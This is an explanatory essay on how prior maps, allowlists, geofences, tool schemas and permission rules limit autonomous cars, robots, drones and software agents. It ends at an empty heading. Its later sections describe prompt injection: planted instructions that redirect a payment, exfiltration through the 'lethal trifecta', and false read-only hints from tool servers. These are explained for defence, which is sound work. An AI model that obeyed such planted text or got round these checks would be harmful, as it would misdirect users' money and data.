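# Prior maps as permissions for autonomous agents, and what happens when the world differs from the map

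## What does it mean for a map to grant permission?

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that chooses its own actions to reach a goal someone has set. Examples include driverless cars, warehouse robots, and language-model programs that write and run software for a user. Most of them work with a prior map, a description of the environment that people or other software made before the agent acts. The environment may be a street, a room, or a collection of files, network addresses or tools. In many designs, the prior map also determines the agent's permission, which is the set of actions the system lets it take at a given moment.

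A self-driving car carries a high-definition map (HD map), a road map accurate to centimetres that holds lanes, road edges, crossings, signals and traffic rules. *Trust, but Verify* (Lambert and Hays, 2021), a study of how such maps fall out of date, describes one public example that gives the type of marking on each lane boundary, the speed limit of each lane, the outlines of crosswalks, and each stop sign and the lanes it governs. When the car comes up behind a parked van, the planning software may plan a move into the lane on the left if the map shows that lane as drivable and the line between the two lanes as dashed. It never plans a path along the sidewalk on the right, even if the sidewalk is empty, because the map has no lane there. Lambert and Hays write of confining a vehicle to legal "rails". A geofence surrounds the whole mapped district. It is a boundary that a vehicle or drone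 may not cross, or outside which some function switches off. The geofence helps to define the car's operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the automated driving system is designed to operate.

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to repair a program that fails its tests. The agent's settings include an allowlist, a list of permitted commands and internet domains, and the system refuses anything not on it. The agent asks to run the tests, which the list permits. It then asks to download a missing software library, but the system refuses because the site is not on the list. Each tool the agent can use has a tool schema, a machine-readable description of the tool's name, purpose, arguments and argument types. The agent works inside a sandbox, an enclosure that limits which files, programs and networks it can reach. The operating system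 or a virtual machine enforces those limits.

Computer security already has terms for this arrangement. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder use "principal" for the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and "domain" for the set of objects a principal can currently access directly. The coding agent is a principal, and its settings set the limits of its domain, much as the lanes on the HD map do for the car.

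### Information and authority

A map can enter a decision as information, as one input among others. Suppose the map makes it 99 per cent likely that a lane is open, and the cameras then detect a row of cones, which is 1,000 times likelier if the lane is closed than if it is open. Bayes' rule turns odds of 99 to 1 in favour into odds of 99 to 1,000, so the chance that the lane is open drops to about 9 per cent. If the software had started from certainty, no number of cones would have changed its estimate. Lambert and Hays have this case in mind when they warn that maps used as "hard priors" could lead to confident but incorrect assumptions.

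A map can also serve as an authority that determines what the agent may do. This differs from certainty, because a hard prior is still a belief about the world and authority requires no such belief. The coding agent's allowlist does not imply that the unlisted site is dangerous. Even if the agent had excellent evidence that the site was harmless, the request would fail, because the check depends only on the list. Whoever wrote the list has already made the judgement, and the design prevents the agent from revisiting it. This can be a reasonable design because the agent's own judgement may be poor, or someone may be trying to mislead it.

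*Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (Millikan, 1995) borrows Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a grocery list that can serve as either a shopping list or an inventory. When the list and the bag of groceries disagree, the mistake is in the bag if the list is a shopping list, and in the list if it is an inventory. A road map used as information is like the inventory, so if a road crew moves a lane line, the map is wrong. A map used as authority is like the shopping list, so if a car strays over a mapped boundary, the car is in the wrong place.

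A single map often both describes the world and directs the agent. Millikan argues that some representations do both at once. A hen's food call, for example, signals that food is here and brings the chicks running, with no separate step of reasoning in between. Robot maps are somewhat similar. A common design divides the floor into a grid and gives every cell a cost, which the route planner tries to keep low. According to ROS Wiki's *costmap_2d*, the documentation of an open-source package for such grids, a raised cost may reflect a user's wish to keep the robot out of part of a building, whether or not there is an obstacle. Nav2's *Costmap 2D*, which documents a later package, lists keep-out and speed filters that sit on top of the obstacle layers. Once the layers merge, the planner has only a number for each cell. But if a sensor then finds bare floor in a high-cost cell, the right response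 depends on where the number came from. The robot should be allowed in if the cost came from a pallet that someone has since removed, but not if it came from a keep-out zone.

*Against representations with two directions of fit* objects to the idea that one representation can both describe and direct. In its example, a list includes bananas and a basket contains none. If the list must be changed to match the basket and the basket to match the list, one person strikes bananas off the list while another puts bananas in the basket, and the two disagree again, without end. The problem arises when the same content both describes and directs. Millikan's hen avoids it because "here is food" and "come and eat" are different contents. A lane on an HD map can avoid it in the same way, since it describes a strip of asphalt with a dashed line on its left and separately permits vehicles to drive there.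 But the map doesn't settle whether the permission lapses when the description turns out to be false, so a designer still has to decide.

### Permitted and acceptable actions

A little notation makes the possible errors easier to keep apart. Let M be the prior map and P(M) the set of actions that the system permits on the strength of it, given the agent's present position. Let W be the world as it is, and A(W) the set of actions that are acceptable there, meaning both safe and authorised. Safety then requires

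P(M) ⊆ A(W),

or in words, that every permitted action is also acceptable. An action that lies in P(M) but outside A(W) is a false permission: the map allows it, and the real situation makes it unsafe or unauthorised. An action that lies in A(W) but outside P(M) is a false refusal: the map forbids it, and it would have been fine.

Lambert and Hays give road examples of both false permissions and false refusals. In one of the real changes they recorded, a dashed white line had become a double solid white line. A car using the old map would still treat a lane change as permitted, although the new line prohibits it where the law bars crossing a double solid line. This is a false permission, even though only the paint changed. Elsewhere, a double solid yellow line had disappeared. The old map would still prohibit a manoeuvre that the new layout may well allow, which would be a false refusal.

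Suppose the owner of a domain on the coding agent's list lets the registration lapse, and a stranger buys the name. The agent's requests still go through, but they now reach someone the user never meant to trust, so the listing has become a false permission. A false refusal occurs if the maintainers of a library move their downloads to a new, unlisted address and the agent cannot fetch a file that its user would have approved.

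A mismatch here is a difference between the map and the world that affects what the agent should be allowed to do. Many differences don't count as mismatches in this sense. For example, Lambert and Hays want a map-change detector to ignore the season, the light and fading road markings, since none of these alters the geometry of the lanes.

The safety condition puts no limit on false refusals, so a system that permitted nothing would satisfy it. For the agent to be useful, P(M) must also include most of what the job requires, and each entry added could be a false permission. P(M) changes when someone edits the map or the rules for reading it, but A(W) changes whenever the world does, so the condition can hold on the day of the survey and fail later without any change to the agent. The agent cannot compare P(M) with A(W) directly, because its sensors, or the replies its commands return, give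 it only partial and sometimes wrong evidence about the world.

### What a missing entry means

No map records everything, so its designer needs a rule for interpreting what it leaves out. The classic rule comes from database theory. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, named it the closed-world assumption, which treats a statement as false if the recorded facts do not prove it. In his example, if an airline's database has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse, one concludes that the flight does not connect those cities.

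A smaller example of his has four teachers (a, b, c and d) and three students (A, B and C). The database records that a teaches A and B, b teaches B, and c teaches C. Suppose we ask who does not teach B. Under the more cautious open-world assumption, ordinary logic yields no names, because the records don't rule out that c or d also teaches B. Under the closed-world assumption, the system adds the negation of every simple statement it cannot prove, so the answer is c and d. This is convenient because nobody has to record the negative facts, which outnumber the positive ones eight to four here and by far more in an airline's network.

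Reiter was explicit that the rule presumes total knowledge of the domain. A companion paper, *On Reasoning by Default*, considers a timetable whose compiler does not know whether the airline flies directly from Vancouver to Chicago. The timetable lists no such flight, so the rule concludes that there is none.

The rule can contradict the database it is applied to. Suppose a road has two reversible lanes, and the database records only that at least one of them is open northbound. The record doesn't establish that either particular lane is open, so under the rule both count as closed, which contradicts the record. Reiter proved that this cannot happen in a consistent database of Horn clauses, each of which contains at most one positive claim. A plain list of permitted items is such a database, which is one reason lists are easy to enforce.

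Whether a missing entry permits or forbids an action depends on what the entries record. An allowlist records what is permitted, so anything absent is not permitted. An obstacle map records what is blocked, so anything absent is not blocked and the robot may go there. A blank allowlist therefore permits nothing, while a blank obstacle map lets the robot go anywhere. If L is the set of listed actions, O the set of actions that would run into a recorded obstacle, and U the set of all actions the machine could take, then the permitted set P(M) is L for an allowlist and U ∖ O, everything except O, for an obstacle map.

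Robotics has often chosen the permissive reading on purpose. *Sensor-Based Planning with the Freespace Assumption* (Koenig and Smirnov, 1997) analyses a popular technique in which the robot treats terrain as clear unless it has information to the contrary, plans the shortest path to its goal, and replans whenever it detects an obstacle. The paper shows that the technique can guarantee good performance, measured by the length of the journey, on some layouts, including grids, though it is not the best possible in the worst case. If the robot can see a wall in time to stop, wrongly assuming the way is clear only leads to a detour. But at the top of a staircase that its sensors cannot detect, the same assumption would falsely permit the robot to keep going, and it could fall.

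A robot's designer can choose whether it treats unmapped ground as passable. *Map-Based Strategies for Robot Navigation in Unknown Environments* (1996) compared optimistic, pessimistic and average-value assumptions about unmapped ground on randomly generated terrain, and average values worked best across small regions. The grid packages described earlier can hold a third value, "unknown", beside "free" and "occupied". According to the ROS Wiki, whoever uses the grid decides how to interpret that value, whereas Nav2 treats unknown space as free by default.

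An HD map contains both kinds of entry. Its lanes work like an allowlist, so a lane missing from the map leads to a false refusal. Its stop signs and crosswalks work like obstacles, which take actions away. If a stop sign is missing from the map, a car that relies on the map alone has false permission to drive straight through. Software settings can also mix the two, with one list of permitted commands and another of forbidden ones.

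### Refusal as the default

Security engineers adopted the strict reading early. Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, which Saltzer and Schroeder trace to a suggestion by E. Glaser in 1965, a system denies access unless it has explicit permission to allow it. The principle accepts false refusals in order to avoid false permissions, because false refusals are easier to notice. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that the designers of any large system will overlook some objects. If the system lists what is allowed, an oversight tends to cause a refusal, and people soon notice when they can't get at something they need. If it lists what is forbidden, an oversight tends to allow access, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

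The protection covers omissions, but not entries that were correct when written and have since become wrong, like the lapsed domain or the repainted line, because the list still explicitly permits those. Errors are also hard to detect in a list of only positive entries. Reiter observed that a closed-world database can answer questions from positive facts alone, but needs negative knowledge to check an update. In his example, block A is already on block B when a new record puts B on A, and the mistake can be detected only with a rule that two blocks cannot support each other. Allowlists seldom include such rules.

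Refusing permission may also be unsafe when the agent has a body. Massacci, in *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security*, points out that the 1975 argument assumes that denied access is a safe state. This is reasonable for information, since a user whose request fails can still use whatever was available before. When software controls a physical object, a refusal may leave that object out of anyone's control, and Massacci doubts that "deny control" is safe in general. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, illustrates the original principle with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders can never use to enter and insiders may use to leave only in an emergency. The example also illustrates Massacci's point, because a door that refused everyone would be dangerous in a fire.

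The notation can handle this objection if it counts inaction as an action. Refusing everything else is then safe only when doing nothing belongs to A(W). It nearly always does for a coding agent trying to open a file, but it may not for one that loses permission halfway through converting a live database. A car in the middle of a junction cannot do nothing, because braking, coasting and steering are all actions, and the map may permit none of them on that stretch of road.

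## How does a map limit what a vehicle or robot may do?

A map affects the steering and brakes only through a series of programs, most of which narrow down the possible actions before passing the rest along. *High-Definition Maps*, by Elghazaly, Frank and colleagues, describes the usual sequence in a self-driving car. The software estimates where the car is, detects what is around it and predicts how other road users will move. A routing program finds a route to the destination, and a motion planner turns the next stretch of it into an exact path and speed. A controller then works out the steering, throttle and brake commands. Every step but the last uses the HD map. The controller just follows the plan it receives, so any limit in the map has to take effect earlier.

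### From lanes to a path and a speed

Elghazaly and colleagues divide an HD map into six layers. The base layer is a three-dimensional scan that helps the car find its position. The geometric layer holds lines and shapes, such as lane centrelines, kerbs and crossings. The semantic layer labels these features, so that a point stored only as coordinates in the geometric layer is identified as a stop sign. The connectivity layer joins the lanes into a graph. The fifth layer holds patterns learned from past traffic, and the sixth holds live reports of events such as road closures. The industry has no common standard for what an HD map must contain, so one supplier's format may be unable to record a restriction that another's can.

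A vehicle chooses its route using the map's connectivity layer. Suppose a car is approaching a crossroads in the right-hand of two lanes, and its destination is to the left. The map links the left lane to a left turn, and the right lane to the road ahead and a right turn. On an empty road the car could physically turn left from the right lane, but the map has no link from that lane to the street on the left, so the route search cannot include the turn. It can still find a route that changes lanes before the junction, if the markings allow it, or goes around the block.

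The motion planner then has to fit a path into the chosen lanes, which are the legal "rails" of Lambert and Hays. Many maps also record a drivable area, the surface a vehicle could physically drive on, which can include shoulders and parking bays. A designer may let the car leave its lane and use this area in an emergency. A hard road edge, such as a kerb or a barrier, is a stricter limit, and the planner should discard any path that crosses one. If the map lacks an edge, the car depends on its sensors to avoid whatever is there. A missing hard edge was a factor in one of the recalls by the robotaxi company Waymo.

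The semantic layer gives the speed limit for each lane. It can also hold the road's curvature and a recommended speed, which lets the planner slow the car for a bend that the cameras cannot see yet. At a stop sign or traffic light, the car may not pass a certain point until some condition is met. The map typically gives a traffic light's position and the lanes it governs, while the cameras or a live data feed supply its colour.

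All these limits are tied to specific places, so they also depend on the car's estimate of its own position. Elghazaly and colleagues say this estimate must be accurate to 10 centimetres and warn that an error in it carries through to later steps. If the estimate is off by the width of a lane, the planner applies the neighbouring lane's rules and can permit something that is forbidden in the car's actual lane, even if the map is correct.

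Some planners use a map as input but don't let it restrict which paths they consider. The survey describes a neural planner by Zeng and colleagues that takes in laser scans and a local map, considers physically possible trajectories and picks the one with the lowest learned cost. A path over a kerb is still a candidate, and the car avoids it only if the network has learned to give it a high cost.

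### Closing a road by editing the map

An operator can use the map to enforce the geographical part of a vehicle's operational design domain. Lambert and Hays trace the use of geofenced areas for this purpose to the DARPA Urban Challenge, a 2007 contest for driverless vehicles. The operator keeps its cars off a road by deleting the road from the lane graph or marking it closed.

Nav2, the open-source robot software whose cost grids appeared earlier, has a route planner whose published code shows how this works. The search spreads outward from the starting point along the lowest-cost links and skips invalid ones, such as closed lanes. Suppose a trip from A to D takes four minutes through B and seven through C. If the operator closes the link from B to D, the search returns the seven-minute route. If the operator also closes the link from C to D, there is no route and the trip cannot start.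 The robot doesn't need a camera to recognise either closure. According to Nav2's *Route Server*, an outside program can close and reopen links while the robots are running, so when one robot reports a blocked aisle, all of them can avoid it.

The rest of the operational design domain is harder to put on a map. The definition in *Order to Adopt*, a set of rules from the California Department of Motor Vehicles, also covers environmental conditions and the time of day. A car needs separate checks for these unless someone updates the map each time conditions change, for example when fog comes in.

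A closure also has to deal with cars already inside the closed area. Under California's rules, an emergency official such as a police officer or dispatcher can send a manufacturer an "emergency geofencing message", which identifies a place by its address, intersection or coordinates. The manufacturer must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes of receiving the message, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Deleting the streets from the map would leave a car inside the area with no permitted way out, so the software needs a rule that lets cars drive out but not in.

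Researchers differ on whether short closures belong in the map. Lambert and Hays would leave cones, barriers and temporary lanes to the car's own sensors. Elghazaly and colleagues include closures and construction areas in the map's live layer, though they concede that this layer needs sophisticated communications. Sensors detect what is actually on the road, but only once the car is close. A live layer can keep the car away from a closure entirely if someone has reported it and the report has arrived.

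### Ford BlueCruise: a function that the map unlocks

A map can also control a single function of a vehicle that is free to go anywhere. Ford's BlueCruise partial driving automation steers and controls speed while a human driver supervises. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined it after two fatal crashes of 2022 Mustang Mach-E cars, and its report, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), describes how the system determines when drivers may take their hands off the wheel.

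BlueCruise has a hands-required mode and a hands-free mode. To start either one, the car must be centred in a lane with visible markings on both sides, and the driver must be looking ahead and applying some force to the steering wheel. Both modes also have minimum requirements for lane width and curvature. Hands-free mode works only on "Blue Zone" roads, which are certain limited-access highways that have detailed mapping and meet further criteria for lane width and curve radius. The map data come from an outside supplier. The driver also needs a subscription.

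In a Blue Zone, the driver can let go of the wheel once hands-free mode is on, and the system monitors only the driver's gaze. In hands-required mode, it also checks the steering wheel and shows a visual warning after 15 seconds without force on it. The maximum cruise speed is 113 mph in hands-required mode and 80 mph in hands-free mode. If the driver accelerates past 80 mph in hands-free mode, the system switches to hands-required mode.

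Hands-free mode is therefore available only in the mapped Blue Zones, even if the lane markings on other roads are clear. Inside a Blue Zone, the car can still turn the mode off based on camera data, for example when the lane markings disappear.

The map determines where the car allows hands-free driving, but it is only one source of information about speed limits. An optional feature, Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control, combines the map's limits with those on signs the camera detects, and uses the camera's if the two disagree. Even with this feature on, the driver can set a cruising speed up to 20 mph above the detected limit, and BlueCruise also works with it off. The car does not record the limit it detected, so it is hard for an investigator to tell afterwards whether the map or the camera was wrong.

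A work zone alone does not turn off hands-free mode. A closed or narrowed lane typically does, but a lower speed limit has no effect unless Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control is on. That is why hands-free mode could still be available in the Philadelphia work zone where a Mach-E hit two stopped cars in March 2024, killing both drivers.

A Blue Zone also does not guarantee that the car can handle whatever is on the road. Above 65 mph, BlueCruise's adaptive cruise control does not slow down for stationary vehicles. Ford chose this because the sensors can mistake a sign or an overpass for a stopped car, and sudden, needless braking affects the traffic behind. Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, still operates at those speeds, though the driver can turn it off. Ford told investigators that it would not expect the current generation of such systems to react to a stationary vehicle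 in conditions like those of the two crashes, which happened at night and at high speed. Between 65 and 80 mph, the map can therefore permit hands-free driving even though the driver may be the only safeguard against hitting a stopped car. The NTSB recommended federal guidelines that would base maximum speeds on the capabilities of the whole system.

### Keep-out and speed masks for indoor robots

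An indoor robot usually has no lanes or road signs to follow. Its basic map is often an occupancy grid, in which 0 marks a free cell, 100 an occupied one and −1 an unknown one. To forbid part of the floor, an operator adds a mask, a second grid laid over the first. Nav2's *Navigating with Keepout Zones* explains how to make one by opening a copy of the floor map in an image editor and painting the forbidden areas black. In the default mode, the software reads a dark pixel as 100 and a light one as 0.

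The code that merges the two grids, by Merzlyakov (2020), in *keepout_filter.cpp*, goes through them cell by cell. The mask's value replaces the existing one if it is higher, or if the existing cell is unknown. Here is a floor of three rows and five columns, using the 0 to 100 scale throughout:

| Row | Floor map | Keep-out mask | Merged grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
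| 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 100, 100, 0 | 0, 0, 100, 100, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 100, 0, −1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 100, 0, 0 |

A robot at the left end of row 2 needs to reach the right end. On the floor map it can go straight across in four moves. The mask forbids two free cells on that path, and a pillar blocks row 3, so the robot has to go through row 1, which takes six moves. The mask has a 0 where the pillar stands, but the pillar stays on the map because 0 is lower than 100. The last cell of row 3 is unknown on the floor map, but the mask's 0 makes it free, even though nobody may have checked what is there. If the operator has told the robot to avoid unknown ground, that instruction no longer keeps it out of this cell.

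Values from 1 to 99 mark areas that the robot may enter but should leave soon. An operator can also paint the whole mask black except for a few lanes, so that it works like an allowlist, but it doesn't forbid everything else by default. If the mask fails to arrive, the program logs a warning and leaves the whole grid unchanged. It also leaves cells beyond the mask's borders unchanged. The robot may enter any unchanged cell that the floor map shows as free, including places the operator meant to forbid.

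A robot also has separate grids for planning a route and for driving it. If the mask is only on the planning grid, the robot plans around the forbidden zone but may still clip a corner of it. Putting the mask only on the driving grid keeps the robot out of the zone, although its planned path may run straight through. Nav2 recommends using the mask on both in most cases. Even then, part of the robot can cross into the zone, because some planners check only the robot's centre unless the operator adds a margin, as Nav2's *Keepout Filter Parameters* warns. Another setting, off by default, replaces the forbidden values with high but passable ones so that a robot already inside the zone can drive out, much as a car would need to after an emergency closure.

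Speed masks use the same kind of picture with a different meaning. Nav2 calculates the limit as

speed limit = mask value × multiplier + base,

and its example sets the multiplier to −1 and the base to 100. An area painted 25 per cent grey then has a limit of 75 per cent of the robot's top speed, and an area painted 50 per cent grey has a limit of 50 per cent. An unpainted cell has no limit. An operator might expect solid black to stop the robot, since the formula gives 0 per cent. But according to Nav2's *Speed Filter Parameters*, a published limit of zero means no speed restriction, so the darkest paint would remove the limit altogether. The filter itself doesn't slow the robot down either. It sends the limit to the controller, and the operator has to set the controller to receive it.

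A mask can also turn a function on or off depending on where the robot is, as a Blue Zone does. *[Nav2] New Binary Costmap Filter* gives the example of a hospital robot whose camera images stop while it is in a sensitive area and resume when it leaves.

### Enforced and advisory fences for drones

A drone's geofence works similarly, using GPS to find the drone's position. Fortune (2015) described the system used at the time by DJI, the largest maker of civilian drones. The drone checked its position against a map of no-fly zones and, by default, would not take off in one or fly into one. DJI was adding live data on temporary restrictions, such as those above forest fires. Users with verified accounts could temporarily unlock some zones.

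Each European Union member state may define geographical zones where it prohibits drone flights, attaches conditions to them or relaxes the ordinary rules, and it publishes these zones in digital form. An onboard function called geo-awareness compares the drone's position with this map and alerts the pilot to a likely breach. The pilot then has to act on the alert. This kind of geofence is advisory, whereas DJI's original one blocked flights in a zone unless someone unlocked it.

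DJI has since moved from enforced fences to advisory ones, first in the United Kingdom and several EU countries in January 2024, then in the United States on 13 January 2025. According to DJI (2025), the former no-fly zones in its US flight apps became "Enhanced Warning Zones", and data from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replaced the company's own. Pilots get an alert when they fly near controlled airspace, and they bear the final responsibility. DroneDJ's *No more automatic No-Fly Zones* (2025) confirms that the automatic flight restrictions ended. The change reached each user through a map update in the app, which could turn an aircraft's enforced fence into an advisory one.

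In a follow-up that week, DJI defended the decision, partly by pointing to authorized flights that its system had blocked. A pilot could get instant approval from the FAA's automated system to fly near an airport, but still had to apply to DJI and wait for someone there to review the request. The delay was a particular problem for public safety agencies on urgent calls. The old zones also followed an international template for airports that did not always match the FAA's airspace.

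These complaints support different remedies. DJI could have fixed the mismatch with FAA airspace by replacing the data while still enforcing the zones. The delays were a reason to make unlocking zones faster, perhaps by accepting the FAA's approval automatically. The case for ending enforcement altogether depends more on the principle that the operator is responsible, and DJI noted that regulators had not made geofencing mandatory in over a decade. DJI also wrote that there was no evidence the change in Europe had increased risk, but gave no figures. Its claim that the system had always been a tool for education rather than enforcement is hard to reconcile with its 2015 description of drones that by default would not take off.

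The US map now matches official airspace more closely, but it no longer stops a pilot who ignores or misses the alert. If a drone flies a programmed route with nobody watching the app, a warning won't change its course. To keep such a drone out of a zone, the operator has to build the zone into the route planner or enforce it on board.

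## How do allowlists and tool schemas limit a software agent?

A language model only produces text. To read a file or send a payment, it writes a tool call, which names a tool and gives values for its arguments. The program around the model then decides whether to carry out the call. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes one such program. Suppose this program is running the coding agent from the earlier example, which needs a missing software library. The agent proposes calling a tool named run_command with an install command as its argument.

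The program first checks the form of the model's tool call. If the call names a tool that doesn't exist, or its arguments don't fit the tool's schema, the model gets an error message and can try again. This check reveals very little about the world. A schema that asks only for text will accept any text, including a command that deletes the project.

Next, the program compares the tool and its arguments with the permission rules. Rules can distinguish an install command from a delete command, but only by the command's text. Many libraries come with a script that runs during installation, and the install command doesn't show what that script does.

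The rules may require the program to ask the user, who may know things that no rule records, such as whether the project needs a particular library. But the program has to trust the answer, and people who see many questions may stop reading them.

If the user agrees, the command runs inside the sandbox, where the operating system checks each attempt to open a file or reach the network. The sandbox therefore also limits the installation script, which the earlier checks did not cover. But these checks don't test the purpose of an action, so they allow an upload to a permitted site whether it is part of the job or a theft. The sandbox also fails if a flaw in the operating system lets a process escape.

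The result goes back to the model, which may propose another call, and the checks start again. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) applies Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of complete mediation to agents, which requires a system to check every access, not only the first. An agent needs this because its aims can change partway through a task. It may make ten harmless calls and then read a web page containing a prompt injection, text that an attacker has planted to make the agent follow the attacker's instructions.

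### What a server declares about its tools

Many tools run on outside servers, which describe them to agents through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Under the July 2026 specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the agent's software (the client) requests a list of tools from a server. The list gives each tool's name, description and input schema, and may include an output schema and annotations about the tool's behaviour. The specification's example is a weather tool with one required argument, a location given as text. A call without a location fails the schema, but a call naming a place that doesn't exist passes, so the server has to catch that error.

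A tool schema can permit what it leaves out, as an obstacle map does. For a tool with no arguments, the shortest valid schema accepts any arguments. To reject them, the server's developer has to add a line that forbids extra properties, which the specification recommends.

The specification requires servers to validate all inputs and control access. It only recommends that clients show the inputs to the user before a call and ask for confirmation of sensitive operations. The mandatory checks therefore depend on the server's operator, whom the client may have no reason to trust.

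A server's list of tools can also change. The server may announce changes to subscribed clients, and it can state how long a client may keep a stored copy, which is five minutes in the specification's example. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the list no longer varies between connections. It may still vary with the caller's authorization, so a server can omit tools the caller has no right to use. Tool names need to be unique only within one server. If two servers offer a tool named "search", a permission rule that mentions only the name could cover both, so the specification advises clients to add a prefix that identifies the server.

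The annotations include four yes-or-no hints, which a post by the protocol's maintainers, Model Context Protocol (2026), explains:

| Hint | Question it answers | Value if the server gives none |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No |
| destructiveHint | Can its changes destroy something? | Yes |
| idempotentHint | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No |
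| openWorldHint | Does it deal with outside entities? | Yes |

The defaults are the most cautious values, so a server gains nothing by omitting the hints if the client follows the defaults. But many servers do omit them, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

A hint can also be false, as when a server describes a tool as read-only but the tool deletes the user's files. The specification therefore requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it could not trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, wanted clients to ignore such flags. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, part of the documentation for its C# software, comes close to Hosmer's position, stating that clients should never base decisions about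 using a tool on annotations from an untrusted server.

A false claim that a tool is read-only is riskier than a false warning that it is destructive, because a client that relies on the claim may skip a question that would have prevented damage. The false warning only makes the user answer a needless question. A company that runs its own servers can reasonably let read-only tools run without asking the user. The maintainers write that, in practice, most clients trust any server the user has installed.

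Even accurate hints describe tools one at a time, while users often combine tools from several servers. A tool that searches a user's email may be harmless until the same session includes a tool that can send messages to strangers. The maintainers cite what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read a planted instruction, collect the data and send it out. Like the warnings in DJI's current apps, the hints inform a decision but don't block anything. The maintainers recommend network controls or a sandbox to guarantee that a tool cannot send data out.

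### Allow, prompt or deny

Jin and colleagues write the permission check as a function:

D(tool, arguments, state, policy) ∈ {allow, prompt, deny}.

"Prompt" here means asking the user or the host, the application in which the agent runs. The function needs the arguments because the same tool can list a folder or erase it. It also needs the state because the right answer may depend on the session. In read-only mode, for example, the agent may inspect files but not change them.

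Agentao works out the answer in this order:

1. If the call is on a fixed list of unsafe actions, deny it.
2. If the session is in read-only mode and the tool does not carry a read-only flag, deny the call.
3. If a deny rule for this particular run matches, deny the call.
4. Go through the host's rules from top to bottom and return the outcome of the first match.
5. If none matches, do the same with the rules for the current mode.
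6. If there is still no match, prompt if the tool's registration requires confirmation, and otherwise allow the call.

Suppose the host's list allows every command that begins with "git", a program for managing versions of code, and further down denies "git push", which sends code to a shared server. If the agent proposes a push, the broad rule matches first, and the host allows the push without reaching the denial. Swapping the two lines blocks the push and still allows the other git commands. Putting the denial among the rules for the run would also block the push, wherever the allow rule stood. Jin and colleagues check those restrictions early so that a broad permission cannot keep them from applying.

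The sixth step makes the default more permissive than Saltzer and Schroeder's principle would. Agentao rejects unknown tools, but it allows a registered tool that no rule mentions unless the tool is flagged as requiring confirmation. Whoever registers the tool therefore has to set that flag correctly. Read-only mode also depends on a correctly set flag. If a host copied that flag from an untrusted MCP server's hint, a tool that deletes files could run in read-only mode.

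Products differ in the order they use. Suppose a user allows all git commands and adds a rule to ask before any push:

| System | Order of checks | Result for "git push" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Deny, ask, allow | Asks the user |
| Docker's agent | Deny, allow, ask | Allows it |
| Agentao, host rules | As written | Depends on which rule comes first |

According to the companies' documentation, when an action matches both an allow rule and a rule that requires confirmation, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks the user first, while Docker's agent goes ahead without asking. A user who moved the same two rules from Claude Code to Docker's agent would therefore lose the confirmation step without any warning. Docker tells users to narrow or remove the allow rule where they want confirmation.

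Claude Code's order has a drawback too, because a specific rule does not override a more general one. If a user denies all commands for Amazon's cloud service but allows one that lists files there, the listing stays blocked until the user removes the broad denial. Companies can also add hooks, their own scripts that run before the rules. A hook can deny a call, but Anthropic says that a hook's approval does not skip the deny and ask rules.

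### Why listing send_money is not enough

Suppose a user tells an agent to pay $100 to a company named BillPay. While working, the agent reads a message with a planted instruction to pay someone named Mallory. It might propose either of these calls:

- send_money(recipient = BillPay, amount = 100)
- send_money(recipient = Mallory, amount = 100)

If an attacker keeps the expected tool and changes only an argument, an allowlist of tool names still permits the call. A schema that asks for text and a number also accepts it if the new value has the right type. In *ToolFence*, Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) call this within-tool hijacking.

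ToolFence replaces the entry on the list with a stricter rule, which its designers call a capability. For this task, it contains:

- tool: send_money, with a financial effect
- recipient: exactly the one in the user's authenticated request
- amount: exactly the one in the user's authenticated request
- number of uses: one

Before each tool call, a monitor that uses no language model looks for a capability that covers the tool and all its arguments. It then checks that the sensitive values match and that the capability has a use left. The payment to BillPay passes, but the payment to Mallory fails because the name doesn't match. The agent has read Mallory's name in data from a tool, but such data can never create a capability.

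A user may not know the recipient's details in advance, as when asking the agent to pay whoever a certain bill names. ToolFence can then require the recipient to match a given field in one tool's output, such as the tool that reads the bill. The value must have appeared there during the current session, so the monitor denies the payment if the agent has not yet read the bill. This prevents an instruction in some other message from supplying the recipient, but a forged bill still can, because the rule restricts where the value comes from without checking that it is correct. The rule can also let the agent choose harmless arguments, such as the wording of a note.

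Limiting the permission to a single use prevents repeat payments. The monitor reserves that use before it sends the call and marks it as used when the payment succeeds. If the system can verify that the payment did not happen, the agent gets the use back. If the outcome is unclear, the use stays reserved, since a retry might make a second payment.

The capabilities must come from a source that an attacker cannot reach. ToolFence keeps two descriptions of the available tools: a catalogue for the agent, which may include text written by third-party tool suppliers, and a separate manifest for the controller. The manifest lists reviewed tool identities and their schemas, effect types and sensitive arguments. A separate language model turns the user's request into capabilities, and it receives only the request and the manifest. Another model can later review a call that the first did not predict.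 The controller also replaces the model's labels for a tool's effects with those in the manifest, so a payment is still treated as a payment even if the model labels it a harmless lookup.

Suppose a third party's description claims that all payments must go through its own account. This may lead the agent to propose such a payment, but the monitor doesn't use the description, so the payment fails. This protection depends on the first model interpreting the request correctly and on the manifest's reviewers marking the recipient as sensitive. If the reviewers forgot to do so, the agent could choose any recipient and the monitor would not stop it.

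### Policies in a language of their own

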